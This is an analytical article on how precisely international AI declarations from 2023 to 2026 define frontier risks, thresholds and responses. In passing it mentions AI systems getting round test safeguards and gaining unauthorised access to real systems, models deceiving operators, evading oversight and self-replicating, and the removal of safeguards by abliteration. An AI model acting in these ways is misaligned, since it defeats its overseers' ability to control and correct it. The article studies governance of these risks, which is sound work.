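# How precisely international AI declarations should define the frontier risks they name

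## What an AI declaration is and the ways its wording can be imprecise

An AI declaration is a text about artificial intelligence that countries publicly endorse without taking on legal obligations. Examples include summit statements, communiqués and joint calls by leaders. The current series began in November 2023 with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, which hosted the summit. Much of the series concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the harm it might do. The signatories have usually not specified what counts as a frontier risk or at what point one becomes serious. Whether they should, and in how much detail, is disputed.

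In September 2026, leaders and ministers of about twenty countries and the President of the European Commission signed a short appeal, which the office of Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN member states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a stated level of what a model can do, at which a defined response is due. The response here, a meeting of states, is fairly definite, but the signatories named no capability, gave no level, and did not say who would judge whether a model had reached it.

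Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can break into a kind of computer network that had defeated every earlier model. The call gives a neutral reader no basis for deciding whether states would then have to meet. One government might argue that hacking is plainly among the capabilities in question. Another might argue that only help with weapons of mass destruction was meant, and the developer might add that a laboratory test proves little about the world outside. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) paraphrases the clause as being about "agreed-upon thresholds", which is a sensible guess, but the official text has no such qualifier. On the most charitable reading, the leaders perhaps meant the new institution to set the thresholds itself, since setting standards is one of the powers they had in mind for it, but they did not write this.

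### Frontier AI

The signatories at Bletchley defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that could perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming, translating and planning, while a narrow model does only one. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the paragraph that opens with this definition to readers worried about existential risk.

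The same sentence also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" whose capabilities could cause harm, so the declaration could apply to a program that only designs proteins. The UK government's definition, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted in its report on the summit, is nearly identical but leaves out narrow AI. Two definitions of the frontier were therefore in circulation at the first summit, and a specialised biological tool could meet only the declaration's.

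### What a declaration is in law

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is preparing conclusions on texts of this kind. Fife (2026), chair of the drafting committee, presented the first five in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. These conclusions define a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states, or involving international organisations, that "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law.

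Whether a declaration is legally binding depends on what its participants intended. A statement in the text that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that they did not intend to be bound, although other provisions may contradict it. Without such a statement, a lawyer has to infer their intention from several elements together, including the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct. The title does not settle the question, because a document that states call a memorandum of understanding can still be a treaty.

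The September 2026 call does not state its own legal status. That status is still easy to judge, because the leaders "call for" things and address their requests to companies, governments and UN members at large. One might even doubt that the call is an agreement. Santalova (2026), in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reports that an earlier draft used the term "mutual commitment" and that the committee replaced it with "agreement", which it chose not to define. She lists joint declarations among the texts that the topic covers, but an appeal in which the signatories promise each other nothing is a borderline case.

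The words "as such" matter because a text without binding force may still have legal consequences. Fife gives the example of later practice that helps to interpret an existing treaty, and notes that a non-binding agreement can have binding effects under a participant's domestic law.

The larger effects are political. A declaration can set an agenda and assign tasks, as in the September call's request that UN members look into a new institution. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, 28 governments signed the Bletchley declaration, and participants in the two-day meeting also agreed that frontier models should undergo safety tests before and after release. A declaration can also create expectations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) observe in *The Concept of Legalization* that non-binding declarations can over time shape what states do and what they regard as proper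 conduct, and so lead to customary law or more binding agreements. Their example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, an explicitly aspirational text whose ideas later became binding obligations in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Until a declaration leads to binding law, a state that feels let down cannot bring a legal claim, but it can cite the text and apply political pressure. This is easier when the text is clear about what the other side was supposed to do.

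### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues give the standard account of how international rules differ in form. They separate three properties:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses.
- Precision is the degree to which it defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
- Delegation is the degree to which states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply it.

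Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The first four rows below follow Abbott and colleagues' ratings, and the last row applies their scheme to the September 2026 call.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic Community competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
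| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | Moderate to high | Low |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) | Low | Low | Low (an institution is only proposed) |

The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act ruled out legal force and still wrote a fairly precise text. Agenda 21, the sustainable-development programme of the 1992 Rio conference, is also non-binding, yet Abbott and colleagues call it remarkably precise. They presume its supporters thought precision would add to its normative and political value. So being non-binding does not by itself explain why AI declarations are loosely worded.

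Precision also differs from firmness, which is how strongly a text asks for something. Firmness is a matter of obligation and depends mostly on the verbs. In the September call, the leaders ask for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", which is firm language, but they do not say which models companies must test, for what, or what result should stop a release. A sentence such as "states may wish to meet within thirty days of a model's passing test T" would be very soft but quite precise. People who complain that a declaration is weak may mean that it is soft or that it is imprecise, and fixing one problem does not fix the other.

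A precise rule can also be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less. A sign reading "drive slowly" will slow them down, while a limit of 55 will not. Similarly, an AI declaration could set a precise capability threshold so far above what existing models can do that it would require nothing of anyone for years.

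Delegation determines who interprets imprecise wording. Domestic law has many open standards, such as "do not drive recklessly", which work tolerably well because courts apply them case by case and build up precedents. Most international regimes have no such court, and, as Abbott and colleagues point out, the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. Precision and delegation can partly substitute for each other. Precise wording may leave a third party less to decide, so *The Concept of International Delegation* treats precision as a possible sign of low delegation, even though it is a sign of high legalization. When states were negotiating the charter of the International Criminal Court in 1998, the United States pressed for clear and specific definitions of each crime to limit the court's discretion.

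### Vagueness, ambiguity and generality

Wording can be imprecise in several ways, and the usual example is a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, which Hart (1958) imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates, a bicycle or a toy car might or might not be. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Deduction cannot settle the debatable cases because facts do not come already classified, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding them.

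Hart described vagueness, where a word has borderline cases that its meaning does not settle. An AI example is "serious" in the September call, where the leaders write of "serious risks to safety and security". The word covers an engineered pandemic and excludes a misspelt email, but its meaning does not determine whether an intrusion that closes one hospital for a day is serious.

An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. "Vehicle" can also mean the liquid that carries pigment in paint, but the context of the park rule excludes that meaning. Context helps less with the Bletchley definition, where "today's most advanced models" may mean the best models of November 2023 or the best models on the day someone reads the text. The first reading covers more models every month, as ordinary products overtake the leaders of 2023, while the second covers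 a small group whose members keep changing. The governments probably intended the second, which matches how people commonly use the word "frontier", but the wording supports both.

Generality is the breadth of what a term covers. "Vehicle" is more general than "car" because every car is a vehicle but many vehicles are not cars. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) takes a test for this from linguistics, which is to ask whether X is a type of Y. The governments at Bletchley wrote of risks from "intentional misuse". Using a model to plan a poisoning is a type of intentional misuse, and so is using one to write fraudulent letters. The category is very broad, but its boundary is fairly clear because it depends on whether somebody meant to do harm.

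Canfil complains that political scientists use these terms interchangeably. He argues that the confusion matters because a vague rule leads to conflicting interpretations, whereas a general one tends to bring interpreters closer to agreement, a claim he tested in an experiment with lawyers. His own scheme counts vagueness as an extreme form of ambiguity. For declarations it is more useful to separate the two, because they need different remedies. A date would fix "today's". "Serious" needs a number, an agreed list of examples, or a person with authority to decide. "Intentional misuse" may need no fix, unless the signatories want to treat some kinds of misuse differently.

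It can be unclear what even a precisely worded rule covers. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered Hart with the example of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial in the park. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts that Fuller denied anyone could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. He was attacking the idea that language alone fixes even the core of a rule's meaning, not Hart's account of the penumbra. Similarly, researchers might deliberately train a model to deceive its operators, inside a sealed laboratory, to learn how to detect deception. If states had agreed on a capability threshold for deception, this model might cross it on any reading of the words. Whether ministers should then meet would depend on what the threshold was meant to guard against.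 If Fuller is right, a declaration needs some statement of purpose however carefully its signatories define their terms.

### What a risk passage can leave open

A passage about risk has four parts, and it can define some exactly while leaving others open. The hazard is the harmful thing that might happen, such as the release of a pathogen or the failure of a power grid. The cause is how AI would bring it about, for instance through a person misusing a model or a model acting in ways its operators cannot correct. Severity is how much harm there must be before the passage applies. The response is who must then act and what they must do.

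The Bletchley governments were most explicit about cause, naming "potential intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They gave no measure of severity, calling the risks "substantial" and the potential harm "serious, even catastrophic". The September 2026 call focuses on the response, with separate requests to companies, governments and UN members. The leaders say that AI systems have recently got round the safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They do not say whether these are the hazards they fear or only signs of something worse.

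The threshold clause ties the response to what a model can do and leaves out severity, or how much harm results. A model with a dangerous ability might do little harm if its developer tightly restricts access to it, while a mediocre model in wide use might do a great deal. A capability threshold lets states meet before anyone is hurt, but they will meet over some dangers that never materialise. A severity threshold avoids that problem, but if it counts only harm that has already happened, states meet too late to protect the first victims.

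A declaration can settle some matters and leave others open. A government could want the hazards listed by name and the severity figures left to scientists. Or it could want a fixed duty to meet and consult, with a list of hazards that states can add to. Abbott and colleagues describe imprecision in treaties as generally deliberate and seldom a failure of drafting, and the same may well be true of declarations. The positions differ on which of the four parts the signatories should settle themselves and which they should leave to an international institution, national regulators or technical experts. If the signatories leave a part open and appoint nobody to fill it, each government and each company will make Hart's decision for itself.

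## How the main texts have worded the risks, 2023 to 2026

Governments have signed six main sets of AI texts since 2023. Four came from summits at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and two followed in the autumn of 2026. The Seoul set, published in full in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has three parts: a declaration by leaders, an annex on scientific cooperation, and a longer statement that a larger group of ministers signed the next day. A few days before the Paris summit of February 2025, Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, released a draft dated 30 January in its article *Leaked*. The opening of the final version (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) differs from that draft only in small points. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi declaration, and the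 latest text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Text | Hazards named | Causes named | Severity words | Threshold | Task attached | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Intentional misuse; unintended issues of control | "substantial"; "serious, even catastrophic" | None | Identify shared risks; build national policies; support a research network | 28 countries and the EU |
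| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | None | None | None | None | Cooperate through safety institutes and research | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; models evading human oversight | Help to non-state actors; a model's own capability or propensity | "severe" | Promised before the next summit | Identify thresholds; define dangerous capabilities | 27 countries and the EU |
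| Paris summit statement, February 2025 (draft of 30 January) | Risks to information integrity | None | None | None | Continue work on transparency; set up observatories on energy and jobs | 58 countries at first |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | None | None | None | Share voluntary tools, benchmarks and practices | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Models getting round test safeguards and entering real systems without permission | Development outpacing the management of risk | "serious" | "capability thresholds", unspecified | Test models; coordinate standards; explore a new institution | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch |
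| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Misuse in cyber and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields; loss of control; removal of safeguards | Misuse; growing autonomy; misalignment | "serious"; "large-scale"; "systemic" | None | Build a common evaluation framework; publish findings; align incident classes; install shutdown mechanisms | 9 states and 9 companies |

The precision of the wording has varied without a steady trend. The governments at Bletchley named areas of concern and warned of catastrophe, and the ministers in Seoul promised thresholds. In 2025 and early 2026 the summits turned to the benefits of AI and access to it. Weapons, hacking and control returned to the texts in autumn 2026, in looser terms than the Seoul ministers had used.

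### Bletchley and Seoul

In the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, the countries said they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". Naming a domain does not identify a specific hazard within it. Biotechnology risks could include a terrorist's engineered virus, an accidental release from a careful laboratory and the theft of patients' genetic records. The words "such as" also leave the list open, so a government could add nuclear physics without departing from the text. The same sentence mentions disinformation separately, as an existing danger that frontier systems might "amplify".

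The governments' stated reason for stopping there was that the capabilities behind the risks are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This is a fair argument against a closed list of hazards, but a weaker one against saying how much harm counts as catastrophic, since governments can set a threshold for deaths without knowing what will cause them.

The Bletchley Declaration left classification largely to each country. It said that governance could include "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Two signatories could therefore draw up incompatible lists of serious risks without contradicting it. The qualifiers "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times, once in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Still, the first item on the joint agenda was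 to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern", so the signatories apparently hoped to agree on a common list later.

In Seoul six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the EU named no hazards. They referred to "the broad range of risks from AI" and to the particular responsibility of organisations that develop frontier models. The next day, their ministers and those of seventeen more countries described the risks far more precisely.

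The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. This wording specifies who is misusing the model, which stages of the work count, and which weapons. It doesn't cover a model that helps a defence ministry's chemists design a nerve agent, or one that helps a militia build a bomb around stolen radioactive material. The ministers also cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, so a reader unsure what counts as a chemical weapon can consult a treaty.

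The word "meaningfully" is vague. A model might save a terrorist group a few hours of research, or it might solve a production problem that had defeated the group for years. The ministers did not say where between these two extremes help becomes meaningful.

The ministers' other severe risk was a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. An evaluator measures a capability for deception by telling the model to deceive and seeing how well it succeeds, and measures the propensity by giving it ordinary work and watching whether it deceives. The ministers' examples were getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies or alters itself without explicit human approval. Their severe risks did not include cybersecurity,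 one of the two domains that governments had singled out at Bletchley.

The ministers then planned to identify thresholds at which the level of risk from frontier models "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. This wording means an assessor has to imagine the model without its safeguards. A model that could explain how to grow a dangerous virus could be over the threshold even if a filter blocked the explanation, and its developer would then cite the filter as the reason to release it anyway. Elsewhere in the statement, however, the ministers listed "implemented safeguards" among the possible criteria for assessing risk. An assessor would therefore have to ignore the filter when deciding whether the model is over the threshold, but count it when judging how dangerous the released product is.

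The ministers did not say how to measure "severe". Any threshold they identified would have depended on such a measure, so they needed to define severity first, but they did not list this as part of the task.

Summaries of the ministers' promise made it sound firmer than it was. The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. A UK government press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that nations were "to work together on thresholds". The headline of Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* went further, since the ministers had stated only an ambition to develop proposals.

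### The turn to benefits and access

The draft for the French summit opened with digital divides and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The first of its six priorities was making AI more accessible, and others concerned jobs, the environment and conditions for innovation. The only risks that participants specifically undertook to keep addressing were those "to information integrity". They commended the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", which may well refer only to pledges that companies had made in Seoul. Transformer pointed out at the time that the text no longer mentioned thresholds.

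This looks more like a choice of subject than a drafting problem. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The participants were fairly specific on other subjects, welcoming an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency as a partner, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

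The New Delhi declaration, a year later, left out information integrity as well. Of its seven thematic sections, "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to discussing risk. There, participants wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they recognised the importance of "security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures by industry. "Security aspects" can mean protecting AI systems from attackers or protecting people from AI systems, and the passage fits both readings. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "risk", "safety" or "frontier".

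A report by the news agency AFP, carried by Free Malaysia Today, described the declaration as cautious about AI safety risks, from misinformation and surveillance to "devastating new pathogens". This could easily mislead readers, because the examples are the reporter's own and the declaration does not mention pathogens.

Participants in New Delhi also launched separate commitments under the name of frontier AI. One of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*, concerns evaluating how well AI systems work across languages and cultures. The ministers in Seoul had used "evaluation" to mean finding out whether a model was dangerous, so the headings of the two texts suggest more continuity than there was.

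A declaration that describes a hazard vaguely still gives governments more to cite than one that omits it. A government worried about engineered viruses can cite the Bletchley text to argue that its case involves "catastrophic" harm in "biotechnology". Others may disagree, but they have to answer the argument. The New Delhi declaration contains no phrase that could support such an argument.

### The return of weapons and control

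The leaders who signed the September 2026 call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, cited the recent break-ins by AI systems and warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace the management of risk. These worries probably explain much of the change in tone since New Delhi, seven months earlier. The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they did not describe what losing control would involve, and they named no weapons. Theirs is still the only one of the six texts in which crossing a threshold has a stated consequence, a meeting of states.

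Seven weeks later, President Macron of France brought governments and companies together in Paris. The Dutch government published the text they signed as the Paris Declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) are versions of the same text. Because companies signed alongside states, the declaration does not fit neatly within the International Law Commission's draft definition of a non-binding agreement, which was written with states and international organisations in mind.

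The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would focus on "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials), and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The signatories did not define loss of control, which usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

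This sentence covers more risks than the Seoul ministers' paragraphs but defines them less precisely. It brings back cyber risks, adds radiological and nuclear dangers, and now includes misuse by states. But the signatories did not say what a model has to contribute before its use in the CBRN domain becomes dangerous misuse. They included nothing like the Seoul wording on meaningful help, which named four stages from development to use. The ministers had also listed behaviours such as deception and self-replication, for which an evaluator can at least design a test. "Loss of control" is a possible result of such behaviours and is much harder to test for in advance.

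This text also contains the most technical word in the whole series, "abliteration", which means altering a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers "acknowledge" the risk it poses and the importance of dealing with it, which commits them to very little. They made a firmer promise about mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use, but did not say what a model would have to do before they shut it down. A company could therefore install such a mechanism, never use it, and keep its word. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA objected that the text lacks teeth. That objection is about firmness, and a firmer verb would still not specify when developers must shut a model down.

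The signatories saw value in sharing information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and about early signs of serious harm, and in aligning how they classify incidents. Somebody will have to define what makes an incident serious, a task much like the one the Seoul ministers took on. Unlike the Seoul ministers, the Paris signatories set no deadline for this work. They also mentioned the September call by name but did not take up its capability thresholds.

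### Signatures and specificity

The New Delhi declaration has the emptiest risk passage of the main texts and by far the most signatures. AFP counted 86 countries when it came out. An official count put the endorsers at 88 on 21 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported three more within days. The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs has since grown to 92 names: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

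Nine states signed the November text: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Neither the United States nor China signed, and Google and Meta are not among the companies.

Six cases are too few to show that more precise texts attract fewer signatures, and several details of these six count against that conclusion. It is still plausible, because each hazard that a text names may give some government a reason not to sign.

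The number of governments that could have signed varied widely. About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so the 90 states on the list are roughly three-quarters of those present. More than 100 countries took part in Paris in February 2025, and Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) counted 58 that signed, or fewer than six in ten. At Bletchley, the list of supporters is the same as the list of countries represented. The text containing "catastrophic" therefore had the largest share of support among the countries present. The share for November 2026 is hard to work out because the figure of around 50 participants, in Paris and online, in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) includes laboratory heads and researchers as well as heads of government.

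The two Seoul texts show the opposite pattern. Ten countries signed the leaders' declaration, which names no hazard, and 27 signed the ministerial statement, which names two and promises thresholds. The obvious explanation is that more countries took part in the ministers' session than in the leaders', not that precision attracts signatures. Differences in participation could just as well explain the gap between New Delhi and the November text.

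The United States' decisions on whether to sign seem to have depended more on the subject and the politics than on how precise the wording was. Both it and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, although the text contained almost nothing about frontier risk to object to. AFP reported that the United States complained that regulation could hold back innovation. Transformer had predicted trouble with the Trump administration over the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. A year later the United States signed in New Delhi, even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

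The United Kingdom, France and Japan were absent from the September 2026 call when Stanciuc reported on it the day after its launch. All three signed the November text, which names more hazards. Bahrain and Sierra Leone also signed the November text but are not on the New Delhi list.

Causation could also run the other way, from the intended group of signatories to the wording. A host who invites a small group with similar views can include more detail, and a host who wants a very large group may avoid contentious subjects from the start. India's government delayed the release of its declaration by a day to collect more signatures, but the final security passage is the same as in a draft of 10 February, which appears in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). So negotiators did not remove detail from the passage in the last push for endorsements, though they may have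 done so earlier, since the draft is labelled "revised".

The New Delhi and November texts cover different subjects, so comparing them is a poor test of how precision affects governments' support. A proper test would put two wordings of the same risk to the same governments. The next best evidence would be a negotiating record showing that a state withdrew when a definition was added, or joined when one was removed.

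### Measuring imprecision with a dictionary

Judgements of specificity like those above rest on close reading, and another reader might rank the texts differently. Gastinger and Schmidtke (2023) offer a more mechanical method, which they developed for the founding treaties of international organisations. They define imprecision as "indeterminate language that intentionally leaves a wide margin of interpretation" once an agreement is in force. From almost 500 scholarly works they compiled a "dictionary of imprecision". They then borrowed a principle from linguistics, that a single vague word makes the whole sentence vague. The result is a score between zero and one for any written document. If every sentence counts equally, the calculation is

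imprecision = sentences with at least one dictionary word ÷ all sentences

so that a text of twenty sentences, five of which contain a listed word, scores 0.25. Anyone with the same dictionary will get the same number, which is a real advantage over expert ratings.

Gastinger and Schmidtke applied the measure to 76 organisations, and the scores closely matched what earlier scholars had written about those organisations. They expected a treaty to be less precise when it has more member states, when power among the members is more unequal, and when the members delegate more authority. They expected it to be more precise when members pool authority by deciding jointly and giving up individual vetoes. In a sample of major organisations, they found robust support for their expectations about unequal power and delegation.

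The number of states is not among the factors for which they report such support, which is some further reason to doubt that having many signatories by itself makes wording loose. The finding about delegation fits the idea that precision and delegation can partly replace each other. It suggests that states that create an international AI institution may write its charter loosely and leave the details to its staff. But founding treaties are binding and slow to negotiate, so the pattern may not carry over to a summit statement.

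The method also works less well on short texts. The September call has only ten sentences, counting the three numbered requests as part of the sentence that introduces them. One listed word in any of those requests would make all three count as imprecise and move the score by a tenth. The Seoul ministers' sentence about chemical and biological weapons would probably score badly too. If the dictionary includes either "severe" or "meaningfully", that sentence scores no better than the New Delhi one about "potential security aspects".

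A word count also can't detect omissions, so a government could make a declaration look more precise by deleting its risk passage. When participants in New Delhi "take note of" a named voluntary initiative, the sentence may well contain no vague words, and each such sentence moves the score towards precision.

The score's most serious limit for the dispute over AI declarations is that it does not separate vagueness from generality. Replacing "chemical or biological weapons" with "weapons" makes a term much more general, but its boundary is hardly less clear. Replacing "more than a hundred deaths" with "serious harm" creates borderline cases that no reader can settle from the words. If the dictionary contains both new terms, the two changes raise the score equally. Yet if Canfil is right about how lawyers read vague and general rules, two texts with the same score could have opposite effects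 on whether governments read them alike.

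## The case for precise definitions

Governments that want to act together on a text have to read it alike, and the main argument for precise definitions starts from that need. It runs as follows:

1. States can respond jointly to a danger only if they recognise the same event as an instance of it.
2. To do so they need a shared trigger, which is a description, agreed in advance, that each can check against the facts and expect the others to apply in the same way.
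3. Undefined terms such as "serious risk" or "incident" do not give them one.
4. So when something happens, states act separately or not at all.

Christopher LaRoche made a version of this argument about the United States and China in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). He argued that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents to report to each other, or what to do once a report arrives, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. A government that misreads an event may act against the other side. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the kind of case that worries specialists in both countries, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and Washington or Beijing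 has minutes to decide whether the other government attacked.

The premise about undefined terms is too strong. "Incident" has a core of settled cases, in Hart's sense. If an AI system shut down a national power grid, no government would need a definition to see that as an incident. The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that states will fail to act together on borderline cases. That failure would still be serious, because a warning is most useful before the danger is obvious to everyone. Economists have used laboratory games to test a related claim about groups that do not know where the threshold for danger lies.

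How closely states must agree on what they are seeing also depends on what they are trying to do. A joint response requires both sides to recognize the event in the same way. A warning requires only the sender to recognize it, but the receiver must know what would trigger a warning in order to interpret silence. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American model inside a port's computers without having received a warning. If the two governments had promised to report every escaped model, the Chinese side could infer that American officials either did not know about the escape or had intended it. Without that promise, the Chinese side could infer very little from the silence.

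### The red lines campaign

Researchers were calling for specific triggers before the first summit declaration. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published about a week before the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others asked AI companies to make "if-then commitments", stating which safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous capabilities in a model.

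Bengio and Hinton later signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which applies similar thinking to governments. CeSIA, the French group that criticised the Paris Declaration as toothless, runs the campaign with The Future Society, another non-profit. They launched it in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The signatories want an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call uses "red lines" to mean prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

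The organisers give examples of both kinds:

- Prohibited uses would include giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches, killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, undisclosed impersonation of humans, sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation involving children, and superhuman persuasion aimed at large populations.
- Prohibited behaviours would include the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication or significant self-improvement without explicit human authorisation, and building systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose control of them.

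*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website, explains that red lines need precise definitions because a developer cannot show that a system will stay behind a line that is too vague to test. The post proposes two boundaries, one marking where behaviour stops being definitely acceptable and the other where it becomes definitely unacceptable. Experts would then work through particular cases to narrow the grey area between them. This is probably more realistic than trying to eliminate vagueness altogether.

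Some behaviours are much easier to define this way than others. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so an evaluator can check whether a model has copied itself. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, because a model may acquire computing power just to finish a harmless task. The post tentatively suggests defining it as an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An office assistant that saves useful notes for next week might meet that definition, depending on what "substantially" means. The campaign's examples are similarly uneven. Its line on weapons of mass destruction uses "facilitate", which, like the Seoul ministers' "meaningfully assist", leaves unclear how much help is enough.

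The organisers say that they do not endorse any specific red lines and that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. They consider red lines feasible because these are the minimum on which rivals can agree. Rivals may be able to agree on which subjects the red lines should cover, but the organisers have not yet shown that they can agree on the definitions. The list of signatories is little evidence either way, because nobody had to accept a particular line to sign.

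The campaign's organisers hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but participants adopted a declaration that did not contain the word "risk". The organisers also wanted a UN dialogue in Geneva to help define the red lines in July, and a General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement to open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year. By early December, governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call came closest, but they did not specify their "capability thresholds".

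The campaign's organisers report contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries. The same six subjects came up at every workshop: help with CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This suggests agreement on the general areas where lines should be drawn, much as the governments at Bletchley agreed on "domains". But a government still could not tell from the list whether a given model had crossed a line.

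### The US–China incident channel

The most direct test of the shared-trigger argument is an arrangement between the US and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a government dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted that the previous official dialogue was two years earlier. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the talks left out controls on chip exports. The presidents approved a channel at their Washington summit later that week.

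Each government published its own account. The American one appeared in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both in English:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
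| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

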